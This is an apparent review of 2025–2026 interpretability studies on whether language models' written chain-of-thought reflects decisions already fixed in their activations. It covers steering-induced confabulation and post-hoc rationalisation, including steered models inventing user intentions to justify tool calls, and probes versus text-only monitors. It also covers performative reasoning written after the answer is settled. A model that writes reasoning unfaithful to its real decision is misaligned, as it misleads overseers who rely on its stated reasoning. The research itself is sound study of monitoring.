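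To count such cases, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each steered response contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200 judged responses, 47 were confabulations and 40 were non-entailments. Another 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which they call hallucination. The judge found no flaw in the remaining five, even though their answers were wrong. When GPT-5-mini judged the same 200 again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label, and most of the changes were from confabulation or non-entailment to hallucination.

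Cox and colleagues consider the objection that steering flips answers only because it damages the model's reasoning. They reply that random pushes flip fewer answers, and that confabulation takes some competence, because the model has to choose falsehoods that support the new answer. The golf example does seem to show this. But more than half of the sample was incoherent, so their reply applies to only some of the flips. Stronger steering also produced more incoherence, so the responses under weak steering are more trustworthy.

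### Does the decision go through the text or around it?

Confabulation and non-entailment seem to involve different routes from the decision to the answer. When a steered model writes that Messi is a basketball player and answers "plausible", the text may be transmitting the decision. Steering shifts the model towards "plausible", the model writes a claim that fits, and later passes use that claim to produce the answer. On this account, the answer depended on the text even though the text had no part in making the decision. When the model writes only true facts and still answers "plausible", nothing in the text could have produced the answer, so the decision must have bypassed the text.

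Neither inference is safe. A confabulated argument is equally consistent with a model that would have flipped its answer without writing anything. Pasting the confabulated text into an unsteered model would test this more directly, but the misleading-reasoning test is a rough check because it also gives an unsteered model an argument for the wrong answer. That test flipped 52% to 78% of answers on anachronisms, so the text could account for much of steering's effect there. On the social task it flipped 10% to 38%. If steering flips far more answers than that on the same task, then much of its effect doesn't depend on the written reasoning, or at least not on reasoning of the kind GPT-5 wrote.

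A third possible explanation for the confabulation is that the push changed what the model's internal state holds about Messi. "Messi is a basketball player" would then accurately reflect a corrupted state. This is hard to rule out because nobody knows everything else the direction *w* encodes. The tokens it favours are general words like "impossible", which gives no reason to expect it to encode facts about particular athletes, but the push could still change those facts later in the model's computation.

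Non-entailment has a different weakness, because the push was also applied to the tokens where the model gives its answer. A model that has reasoned correctly about limes may still choose wrongly if it is pushed towards "implausible" while choosing between A and B, whatever its state was before the reasoning. The limes example shows that a push can bypass the written reasoning, but not that an answer formed at the colon normally does so.

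Two other studies narrow the question a little by changing something other than the answer token. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* identified a direction for "this option is correct" in three model families, located on the last few tokens of each answer option in the prompt and the delimiter after them. Steering with it made models confabulate reasoning for whichever option the researchers had marked as correct. Because these tokens come before any reasoning, steering only them cannot act directly on the answer token. The study found less post-hoc reasoning on step-by-step mathematics, which is consistent with the weak probe results on logical deduction.

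*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* shows that text a model has already written can shape what it writes next, although the experiments involve no reasoning text. Across twelve models of up to 27 billion parameters, adding the difference between two tools' average activations switched which tool the model chose in 77% to 100% of simple prompts. The model then wrote the arguments for the call, such as a city or a date, in the new tool's format. Changing the tool's name was enough to cause this, so the name shaped the arguments rather than rationalising them. A sentence of reasoning that leans towards "call a tool" could affect the sentences after it in the same way.

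### Talking itself into a call

Esakkiraja and colleagues built their steering direction in the same way, from the activations just before the reasoning. Adding it (injection) pushes the model towards calling a tool, and subtracting it (suppression) pushes the model away from calling one. They tested three strengths on 100 held-out questions per condition, and the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, injection made GLM-Z1-9B call a tool on 79% of the BFCL questions where it would otherwise have declined, but on When2Call suppression prevented only 11% of its calls.

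In one case the user says "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Before the reasoning, the probe puts the probability of a tool call at 0.16, and Qwen3-4B correctly answers that it can't play songs. Under injection, the model's reasoning includes the facts that the request is for music and that the tool only changes the volume, but after a few uses of "maybe" it concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100.

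GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each steered response with the original and sorted the change into one of six categories. On When2Call, they agreed on the category for 58 of the questions where injection had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those, the model had invented something to justify the call, such as a default setting or an intention that the user never expressed. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it, as it did with the volume control. Of the 27 suppression flips the judges agreed on, 18 mainly involved prolonged hesitation. This difference makes sense if the model writes its reasoning to fit the decision, because it needs values to fill in a call's fields but can decline by raising a doubt. In the request for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the suppressed model worries about whether the city name needs a state after it, writes nearly three times as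 much as before, and ends by asking the user for more detail.

Steering did not change some decisions. When asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, the suppressed model wrote 3.6 times as much as it had without steering, including doubts about whether the weather tool accepts a state and whether the user had a particular city in mind. It then made exactly the same call as before. Doubts in the steered text are therefore not enough to show that the decision depends on them.

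### Why thinking makes the model easier to push

Qwen3-4B's reasoning can be switched off, so Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the same model with and without it. With the strongest steering on When2Call, the gap between the two modes was about as wide for suppression (49% with reasoning, 18% without) as for injection (62% with, 29% without).

One explanation is that the written reasoning amplifies the decision. A push tips the model's first sentence slightly towards a tool call. That sentence becomes part of the input for the next one, which tips further, and by the end the input includes several hundred words that favour a call. The salon and volume-control examples appear to fit this explanation. Without reasoning, the initial leaning would have to produce the action by itself.

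The other explanation is that thinking gives the researchers more tokens to steer. They steered the prompt and the decision in both modes, but thinking added hundreds of tokens in between, which they also steered. When the model decides, its attention can draw on all those altered activations, and the words themselves might not matter. If so, steered rows of dots would have the same effect.

The results at weaker settings don't distinguish between these explanations. With the weakest push on When2Call, injection flipped 16% of decisions with thinking and 14% without, and a clear gap appeared only as the push got stronger. This could happen if the text amplifies the push, since a weak push gives it little to amplify. It could also happen if the pushes simply add up, because a decision with a threshold would hide small effects in either case.

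On When2Call, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 420 tokens without steering on the questions where injection flipped its answer, against 158 on the questions where its answer didn't change. Flipped questions also had longer unsteered responses in every other condition, for both models, though in one the difference was tiny. Longer responses contain more steered tokens, which may explain the flips. But a model probably also writes more when it finds a question less clear-cut, and its answers to those questions should be easier to change. Length before steering could therefore just be a sign of a weak initial leaning.

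A different kind of steering, using emotions, gives some support to amplification. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered language models toward emotions and then offered them gambles and similar choices. Their closest analysis was of the same Qwen3-4B. Adding a "fear" direction to its activations made its reasoning anxious and its choices more cautious, as fear does in people. They found that for many tasks, emotional steering without thinking mode was largely cosmetic, changing how the model sounded more than what it chose. Fear isn't an answer to a question about gambles, so something has to turn it into one, and the reasoning is a natural candidate. Here too, though, thinking mode meant more steered tokens, which might explain the stronger effect. Their other method, a prompt that asks the model to take on an emotion, adds nothing to the activations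 of the reasoning tokens. If thinking also strengthens the effect of that prompt on its own, the extra steered tokens can't be the whole explanation. But they draw their conclusion about thinking and sensitivity to emotion for both methods together, so it doesn't show whether this is the case.

Copying the steered reasoning into an unsteered run would separate the two explanations, because steering could then affect the answer only through the text. If most of the flipped answers stay flipped, the text is amplifying the effect of steering.

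### A reasoning model that would not flip

The tool-call results come from reasoning models, but Cox and colleagues ran their main experiments on models that weren't trained to deliberate. They also tested one that was, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Their probes predicted its final answer much less well on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Steering had almost no effect compared with the random baseline, even on anachronisms. They suggest that training a model to earn rewards by reasoning makes its final answer depend more on the text and less on the model's state before the text.

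This may be right, but the null result could also come from the steering method. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design called for a different technique. They did probe it, and could accurately predict its tool calls before any reasoning, though the early readings agreed with the final ones less often than in the other two models. It is still unclear whether the early decision affects the final one in this model, because the one attempt to change it may have used the wrong technique.

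The evidence from steering is also about small models. The largest in which either group flipped answers reliably has 9 billion parameters.

### Strong priors without any steering

All of these experiments push the model into an answer it wouldn't otherwise have given. It's fair to ask whether an early leaning shapes the text when nobody is interfering. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, approached this without looking at activations. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions directly, and treated the probabilities the model gave the options as its prior belief. The strength of the belief is the entropy of those probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1 for *n* options:

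H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With five options, the entropy H is 1 if the model gives each a probability of 0.2, and about 0.14 if it gives one of them 0.96 and the rest 0.01 each. Low entropy means a strong prior. They then examined how a prior could affect both what the model writes in response to the question and how it uses that text to answer.

A strong prior affected both the reasoning and the final answer. When Mistral-7B strongly favoured one option before reasoning on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its reasoning was shorter, focused on that option and gave fewer reasons against the others. The reasoning also more often supported the answer the model gave without reasoning. The relevance and explicitness of the reasoning mattered less when the model answered, and the model seemed to rely on its prior instead. Mistral-7B, which had the strongest priors of the three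 models, did slightly worse on this test with reasoning than without (69% against 71%), while OLMo2-7B rose from 62% to 77%.

Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after the human habit of looking for evidence that suits what one already thinks. The correlations don't fully support that name, because when a model is confident, the answer is often obvious, and an obvious answer needs only a short, one-sided argument. Their last experiment is harder to explain this way. They gave a model reasoning written by another model, using only cases where that reasoning was complete but argued against the first model's direct answer. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral-7B adopted the conclusion of OLMo2-7B's reasoning 83% of the time when its own prior was weak and 51% when its prior was strong. On questions about social situations, the figures were 70% and 38%.

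They take this as evidence that a prior is hard to dislodge. It is also evidence that the written reasoning can affect the answer, because on CommonsenseQA someone else's argument overturned even Mistral's firmest answers about half the time. The edited reasoning in the study by Cox and colleagues also supports this. But a model with a strong prior rarely argues against it, so in ordinary use its written reasoning seldom changes the answer.

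*Committed Before Reasoning* shows how this can go wrong with a single question, whether someone who wants a clean car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, and in at least 85% of the sampled responses under every condition tested. Letting it think for up to 4,096 tokens hardly helped, although nine of the ten correct answers came in thinking mode. A typical response discusses the weather and the effort of walking, nearly raises the question of where the car is, and moves on. These results don't necessarily mean that the model ignored its reasoning, because a model that made the same oversight every time it reasoned would produce the same numbers.

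The study then looked for "walk" in the activations, using a second language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about activations in plain English. Given activations from just before the model committed to an answer, this reader model reported "walk" in 10 of the 16 responses that went on to recommend walking. It reported "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated text, so the signal is probably real. But it also reported "walk" in five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. The study interprets this as evidence that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it at the last moment. However, six responses are very few, and the same result would appear if the reader model was detecting what the question suggests to the model rather than the answer the model was about to give.

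## Whether a readable answer is a settled answer

The doubt about the reader model in the car-wash study applies to probes too. If a probe predicts a model's final answer, something in the activations correlates with that answer. It could be the model's decision, but it could also be the correct answer, some feature of the question that anyone could use to predict the answer, or the word the model is about to write.

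### The right answer or the model's answer

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a probe always gives the correct answer. The probe matches the model's final answer 90% of the time, even though it doesn't detect the model's choice. A second probe does detect the model's choice but misreads it one time in ten. It matches 81 of the model's 90 correct answers and nine of its ten mistakes, so it also scores 90%. The ten mistakes distinguish the probes, because the first matches none of them and the second matches nine.

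A model can have the right answer in its activations and still give a different one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the very small Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. Most of this information had reached the output too. The model always scored "yes" above "no", but usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid (AUC 0.89). Requiring a wider margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Anyone who treated the probe's reading as the model's decision would have been wrong on about half the questions.

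This check isn't possible in studies that keep only correctly answered questions, because the right answer and the model's answer are then always the same. Zahedi and colleagues kept the 258 of their 400 questions that Gemma got right. Their lenses ranked the answer first somewhere before the reasoning about 90% of the time on questions that need one fact, and 39% to 63% of the time on questions that need several facts or steps. On these questions, a plausible wrong answer of the same kind, such as Lisbon instead of Madrid, ranked first at most 5% of the time, so the lenses detect more than the kind of answer the question asks for. On puzzles about putting objects in order, the right answer ranked first before the reasoning only 5% to 7% of the time, less often than the wrong one.

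### What the question gives away

Some things are easy to predict from the activations because they are easy to predict from the question. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate the length of a model's reasoning from its first few tokens. The probes did well on Parity, which asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. But the model counts through the list one digit at a time, so the length of the list is enough to make the same estimate. The probes did much worse on a task where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two points in a graph.

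A probe can similarly use a question's difficulty to predict whether the model will be right. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) probed a model that runs its layers four times for each token. After 48 tokens of reasoning, in responses that hadn't yet stated an answer, the probe predicted correctness on logic questions with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the model's confidence in its tokens. But on a further 1,164 questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe.

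Kirin controlled for question difficulty by pairing a right and a wrong response to the same question. The probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, so it was detecting something about how the attempt was going. But a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which suggests that much of the signal was already in the text.

Mendi and Bent (2026) make the clearest use of a text-only baseline in *Why2Speak*. They gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and had it either intervene, for instance to correct a wrong fact, or stay silent. They tested the model with its reasoning switched on and a version they had fine-tuned to output the decision immediately. For each, they compared a probe on the activations with a simple classifier given only the conversation's text.

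| | AUC for the decision |
|---|---|
| Reasoning model: words of the conversation only | 0.63 |
| Reasoning model: probe before the reasoning | 0.66 |
| Reasoning model: probe 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| Reasoning model: probe at the end of the reasoning | 0.98 |
| Direct classifier: words of the conversation only | 0.62 |
| Direct classifier: probe at the end of the prompt | 0.997 |

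Given the first row, the 0.66 is little evidence of even a weak early leaning, and there is little sign that the reasoning model had any decision before the last quarter of its text. The model did represent the kind of problem it faced before it began reasoning. At that point, a separate probe could tell which of five kinds of problem the conversation contained 51% of the time, against about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The probe's accuracy fell to 34% by the end. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model first recognises what kind of situation it is in and then uses the reasoning to work out what to do.

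The two highest numbers in the table are less impressive than they look. By the end of its reasoning, the model may have just written that it should stay silent, and a probe could pick that up from the text. The direct classifier writes only its decision, so a probe at the end of the prompt reads the activations that are about to produce that decision. The low early numbers are also limited because they come from 196 short, reconstructed conversations. Full conversations did show a modest early signal above the baseline, and Mendi and Bent restrict their conclusion accordingly.

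### The word about to be written

A model working out which of five boxes holds a key might write "It can't be in Box C, because". Just before it writes "Box C", its activations must favour those words in order to produce them. A probe that looks for the model's answer at that point might report Box C, which the model is about to rule out. If the next box the model mentions happens to be the right one, the same probe will seem to have found an early decision.

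Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this by training two probes of the same kind on the same activations. One predicted the next candidate the model would name, and the other predicted its final answer. Their main task, DecisionDepth, is a synthetic puzzle in which every candidate appears once in the same role, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B, with thinking mode off but instructed to write out a rationale, solved 98.7% of these puzzles. For each correct response, Han et al. took the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided the model hadn't yet named the right one.

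The two probes have different chances of guessing correctly. With *K* candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/*K* of the time. The next candidate is always a wrong one at these positions, so a probe that had only learned to avoid the right answer would succeed 1/(*K* − 1) of the time. Han and colleagues subtract these baselines, averaged over the puzzles (E), to get what they call the emission gap:

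gap = [accuracy(next candidate) − E(1/(K − 1))] − [accuracy(final answer) − E(1/K)]

For Qwen3.5-4B this is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. The table gives the results, with guessing rates in brackets. The figures are medians over three training runs of each probe, so the gaps may not exactly match those calculated from the accuracies.

| Model and task | Next candidate | Final answer | Emission gap |
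|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, public logic puzzles | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.511 |

The last row is weaker evidence because it includes some responses that had already named the answer. Only 61 responses to the public puzzles had not yet named it, so Han and colleagues used a larger set.

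They also followed the final-answer probe through the DecisionDepth responses. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, the probe was right 18% of the time, which is chance. Its accuracy was 39% four tokens before the answer and 86% one token before, then fell to 39% two tokens after the answer appeared. A study that probed only near the end of these responses could report that the answer was very readable, even though it was readable for just a few words.

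To test whether the probe was too weak to find the final answer any earlier, Han and colleagues planted a signal for it. They added the model's own vector for the right candidate to the activations at full strength, a tenth and about a thirtieth, and retrained the probe each time. On DecisionDepth with Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was 97.5%, 31.7% and 24.9%, compared with 22.1% when they planted nothing. So any natural signal along that direction was weaker than the smallest planted one. The model could still encode its answer in another direction, which this control wouldn't reveal. On the public puzzles, the probe missed the planted signal at a tenth of full strength, so its failure to find a natural signal there is much weaker evidence that none exists.

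The DecisionDepth result is consistent with a model that hasn't worked out the answer yet. If so, the second probe's low score is correct, because there was no early decision to find. The experiment shows that a probe for candidates can score almost perfectly at a point where the model has no readable decision.

### Where the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues got the opposite result in a second experiment, whose rules they fixed before generating the data. They used Qwen3-8B with thinking on, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. This time the probes pooled information from all the text so far instead of reading a single token. Boppana and colleagues had also used pooled probes, and had found that single-token probes did little better than chance in long reasoning. One probe predicted the next option letter the model would mention within 64 tokens, and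 the other predicted its final letter. Han and colleagues scored both only where the two letters differed, so the final-answer probe couldn't succeed by detecting the next letter to be mentioned.

Over 467 questions, at the earlier of two layers, the probe for the next option beat a baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 23 points, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 63. The difference between the two probes was nearly the same at the later layer. Part of this difference arises because the final answer stays the same throughout a response, while the next option keeps changing and is therefore harder to predict.

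Two other results from this experiment are better evidence that the second probe was reading the model's choice. The probe beat the baseline by 40 points even before the model had mentioned any option letter. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. This is the test from the 90% example, which a probe for the correct answer would fail.

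It isn't clear why the two experiments disagree, because they differed in model, task, thinking mode, positions and type of probe. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by running two models on both tasks with the new method. They reported no results for DecisionDepth because the probes for the next candidate failed to train properly. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B showed the same ordering as Qwen3-8B at one layer, in a run they label exploratory because it had failed an earlier training check. Qwen3.5-4B had also given the 0.70 gap on DecisionDepth, so the choice of model is probably not the whole explanation. The difference in task is a plausible explanation, since a model can often recall the answer to an exam question but has to work through a puzzle whose facts it has never seen.

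### How early an answer becomes readable

Xu and colleagues found a similar split between tasks. They probed Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on their 12 tasks. On Parity, the probe's accuracy in predicting the final answer stayed at about 50%, or chance, until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 94% for the large model and 97% for the small one.

On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often decode an answer within the first few tokens. But these early answers were correct less often than Qwen3-32B's direct answers without reasoning. Xu and colleagues infer that the model has a vague sense of the answer at this stage, not a plan for reaching it. The early answers may also be less accurate because the probe extracts less from the activations than the model would.

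They stopped the reasoning and had Qwen3-32B answer at once whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. This happened on 16% of the commonsense questions, 12% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity questions, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. So a confident early reading can identify questions on which the model doesn't need its written reasoning, even if the probe isn't reading a finished decision.

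A more direct way to test whether a model has settled its answer is to make it answer before it finishes its working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares such forced answers with probes. The probes could read the carries in a calculation at the prompt, but the model's preferred answer usually became stably correct only near the end of the text. On this account, being able to read an answer early doesn't imply that the model currently prefers it or that later steps won't change its preference. The forced-answer measure counts only correct answers, so it would miss a model that had settled on a wrong one.

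### What a claim of early commitment needs

A claim that a model committed early needs two controls. A text-only baseline tests whether clues in the question explain the probe's accuracy, and a second target at the same position tests whether the next word does. The baseline should also include any answer text available to the probe. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes on the activations.

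Shuffled labels guard against a different problem, that the probe may learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label words by part of speech, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real labels, at 97.2%, but scored only 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points.

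*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because giving each word a random label makes the task unnatural. For example, "love" might always be a noun and never a verb. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing, adds that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from single words to properties of whole sentences.

A probe of written reasoning can easily exploit the position of a token. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the real labels only among states at the same point in the reasoning. A probe that had learned only position would do equally well on the shuffled labels. A shuffle test by Han and colleagues failed on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The probe still scored 43%, when guessing would give 33%, because models tend to discuss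 options in order, which makes the next letter partly predictable. Han and colleagues therefore withheld their verdict on that model.

Such controls cannot show that the model uses what a probe finds. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers removed a property, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations. Sometimes a property that probes could read very well mattered little to the model's own task. But in another study, changing the activations in the direction a probe indicated improved the model's grammar on hard cases.

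Han and colleagues first tried steering the activations towards a different candidate. They had decided beforehand that the method had to work at the point where the model writes its answer, but it changed none of 400 answers there, so they drew no conclusion from it. They then replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no intervention. Activations just before a word have to carry that word, so the 70% result is close to guaranteed, and discussing the candidates in a different order gives no reason to expect a different conclusion. The results therefore don't establish that the next word and the final answer are separate things inside the model. Han and colleagues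 planned the second test only after the first had failed and treat it as exploratory.

Mendi and Bent intervened on the text instead. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 28% of the model's decisions, and replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40%. They attribute the difference to the content of the first half of the reasoning. They found no decision with their probes at the halfway point, so the text seems to have been influencing the decision before any decision was readable. However, nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which the model almost always does with its reasoning switched off. Some of the difference may be because half a real chain of thought keeps the model in its reasoning mode better than filler does.

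Zahedi and colleagues have not yet intervened on the answers their lenses find before the reasoning, although they say their viewer makes such a test easy to run.

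## How much is written after the answer is fixed

Han and colleagues found that a probe can pick up the next word instead of the final answer. Researchers avoid this problem if they make the model answer immediately, because they then see its own choice. They can do this at many points in a response to estimate how much of the reasoning comes after the answer has stopped changing. Estimates range from about a sixth of the text to nearly nine-tenths, partly because studies differ in which questions they keep and when they count an answer as fixed.

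### Asking for the answer after every sentence

To use forced answering throughout a response, researchers first let the model finish reasoning and record its final answer. They then give it the question again with only the first sentence of that reasoning, followed by the marker it normally writes when it stops reasoning and the start of an answer for it to complete, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". Repeating this with one more sentence each time produces a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ comes from the question alone and Aₙ from all of the reasoning.

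On the Opera House digit puzzle, a model forced to answer at different points might give 19 with no reasoning, 22 after writing that "Canberra" has eight letters, and 25 after writing 15,784. If it then writes two paragraphs of checks and its forced answer stays at 25, those paragraphs come after the answer is fixed.

Boppana and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and cut the reasoning at paragraph breaks instead. After each cut, they had the model produce one token and converted its scores for A, B, C and D into probabilities.

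Stopping a model in the middle of a calculation to force an answer can change what it would say. Boppana and colleagues saw signs of this in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, its large reasoning model. Forced answers matched the final answer less often in the second half of the reasoning than in the first, even though a probe on the same text did not get worse. They suspect that the interrupted model builds a plausible answer out of whatever it is calculating. Forced answering can therefore make a settled answer look unsettled. It can also make an unsettled answer look settled, because the answer prompt pushes the model to choose when it might have kept weighing the options.

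### Two large models on easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues applied forced answering to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and the harder ones were the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Every question had four answer options.

The researchers compared forced answering with two other ways of predicting the model's final answer from part of its reasoning. One was an attention probe, which predicts the answer from a weighted average of the activations at the tokens so far, using weights it learns in training. They trained it on pieces of reasoning of random length so that it would work anywhere in a response. On MMLU questions it hadn't been trained on, the best probe for R1 was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions.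 The same kind of probe trained on random labels was right 28% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The other method used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor that read only the text. Given R1's reasoning so far, it either named the option R1 seemed likely to choose or reported that it couldn't tell. It was instructed not to solve the question itself.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up only later. Boppana and colleagues call this **performative reasoning**, meaning that the model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. To measure it, they plotted each method's accuracy against position in the response, smoothed the curves, and compared their slopes in each twentieth of the response:

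performativity rate = average of | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

If a probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over a response while the monitor's rises from 30% to 95%, the slopes over the whole response are 0.10 and 0.65. The rate is their difference, 0.55. If the two accuracies rise at about the same pace, the rate is close to zero. The table also gives the rate calculated with forced answers instead of the probe.

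| | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU (easier) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond (harder) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU (easier) | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond (harder) | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's rate differs sharply between easy and hard questions. The gap is much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on hard questions is still about half its rate on easy ones. This may be partly because the researchers trained the probe on MMLU, and it predicted only 51% of GPT-OSS's GPQA answers. But the forced answers, which need no training, show nearly the same pattern.

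The rate has two weaknesses as a measure of idle text. First, it compares slopes, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. R1's near-zero figure therefore means that information in the text and in the activations grew at about the same pace, and the probe was still somewhat ahead on those questions. Second, the monitor was told to say it couldn't tell unless the text showed a clear direction. A reader more willing to guess would have answered sooner, so some of the gap on easy questions must come from this instruction.

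The best probe's average accuracy on MMLU also rose with model size, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion, 73% at 32 billion and 88% for R1, which has 671 billion. For the smallest model, accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues conclude that smaller models need more of their written reasoning to answer the same question. However, size isn't the only difference, because the smaller models were Qwen models further trained on R1's outputs.

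### When the model changes its mind

Long reasoning contains many sentences that begin with "Wait" or "Actually". If the model's internal answer never changes, these sentences are as performative as the rest. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. They then picked out the responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. For R1 on MMLU, these were 215 of 522 responses, and they contained 0.020 changes of mind per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

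Changes of mind are about twice as common when the model's internal answer is less certain, which is good evidence that many of them mean something. But this doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief. Even in responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, the rate was 0.020, or one change of mind in every fifty steps. And the comparison group includes every response whose confidence was ever below 90%, whether or not the favoured answer changed.

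If written doubts reflected internal ones, the two should occur at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence and checked whether a written change of mind followed within ten steps. On MMLU, changes of mind in R1's text were about twice as common after a jump as otherwise, but on GPQA the link disappeared. For GPT-OSS, some changes of mind seemed to come before the jump, which would fit the text changing the internal answer. The results varied with the window size and the threshold, and the researchers draw no conclusion about whether the jump or the change of mind comes first.

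Single responses are easier to interpret. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in R1's answer was over 90% before the reasoning began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe predicted the answer that is correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 discussed the options. At the 38th step, R1 wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 90% would have produced an answer that R1 later rejected.

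### One sentence that fixes the answer

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answering to look for the sentence where an answer becomes fixed. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on two sets of competition mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond.

After each sentence *i* they recorded the *step confidence* pᵢ, the probability that the model gives to its top choice for the first token of the answer. The **commitment boundary** i* is the sentence that raises this confidence the most:

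Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

i* = the sentence *i* with the largest Δᵢ

Suppose the confidence is 0.10 given the question alone, then 0.12, 0.11, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.91 after each of five sentences. The third sentence is the boundary because it raises confidence by 0.75. The last two sentences form the tail, which Scalena and colleagues call *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

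In 3,119 gpt-oss-20b responses to one of the mathematics sets, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Depending on the task, this rise came after 13% to 23% of Gemma's reasoning tokens and after 43% to 68% of gpt-oss-20b's.

A model can be confident of an answer that it later drops, so Scalena and colleagues set a threshold halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence with all of it:

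τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

They call a forced answer a *mid-guess* if its confidence is above τ but it differs from the final answer. On the same mathematics set, gpt-oss-20b's responses with mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. When the model answered the same question several times, it tended to pass through the same mid-guesses. Mid-guesses therefore seem to be part of how the model works through a problem, so the text before the boundary probably helps it reach the final answer.

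After the boundary, confidence stayed above τ in every response, but this doesn't rule out large drops. In the example above, where τ is about 0.51, confidence could fall from 0.86 to 0.55 without crossing it. Scalena and colleagues also point out that they looked only at the model's top answer, so they would have missed a sentence that moved probability between answers without changing which one led.

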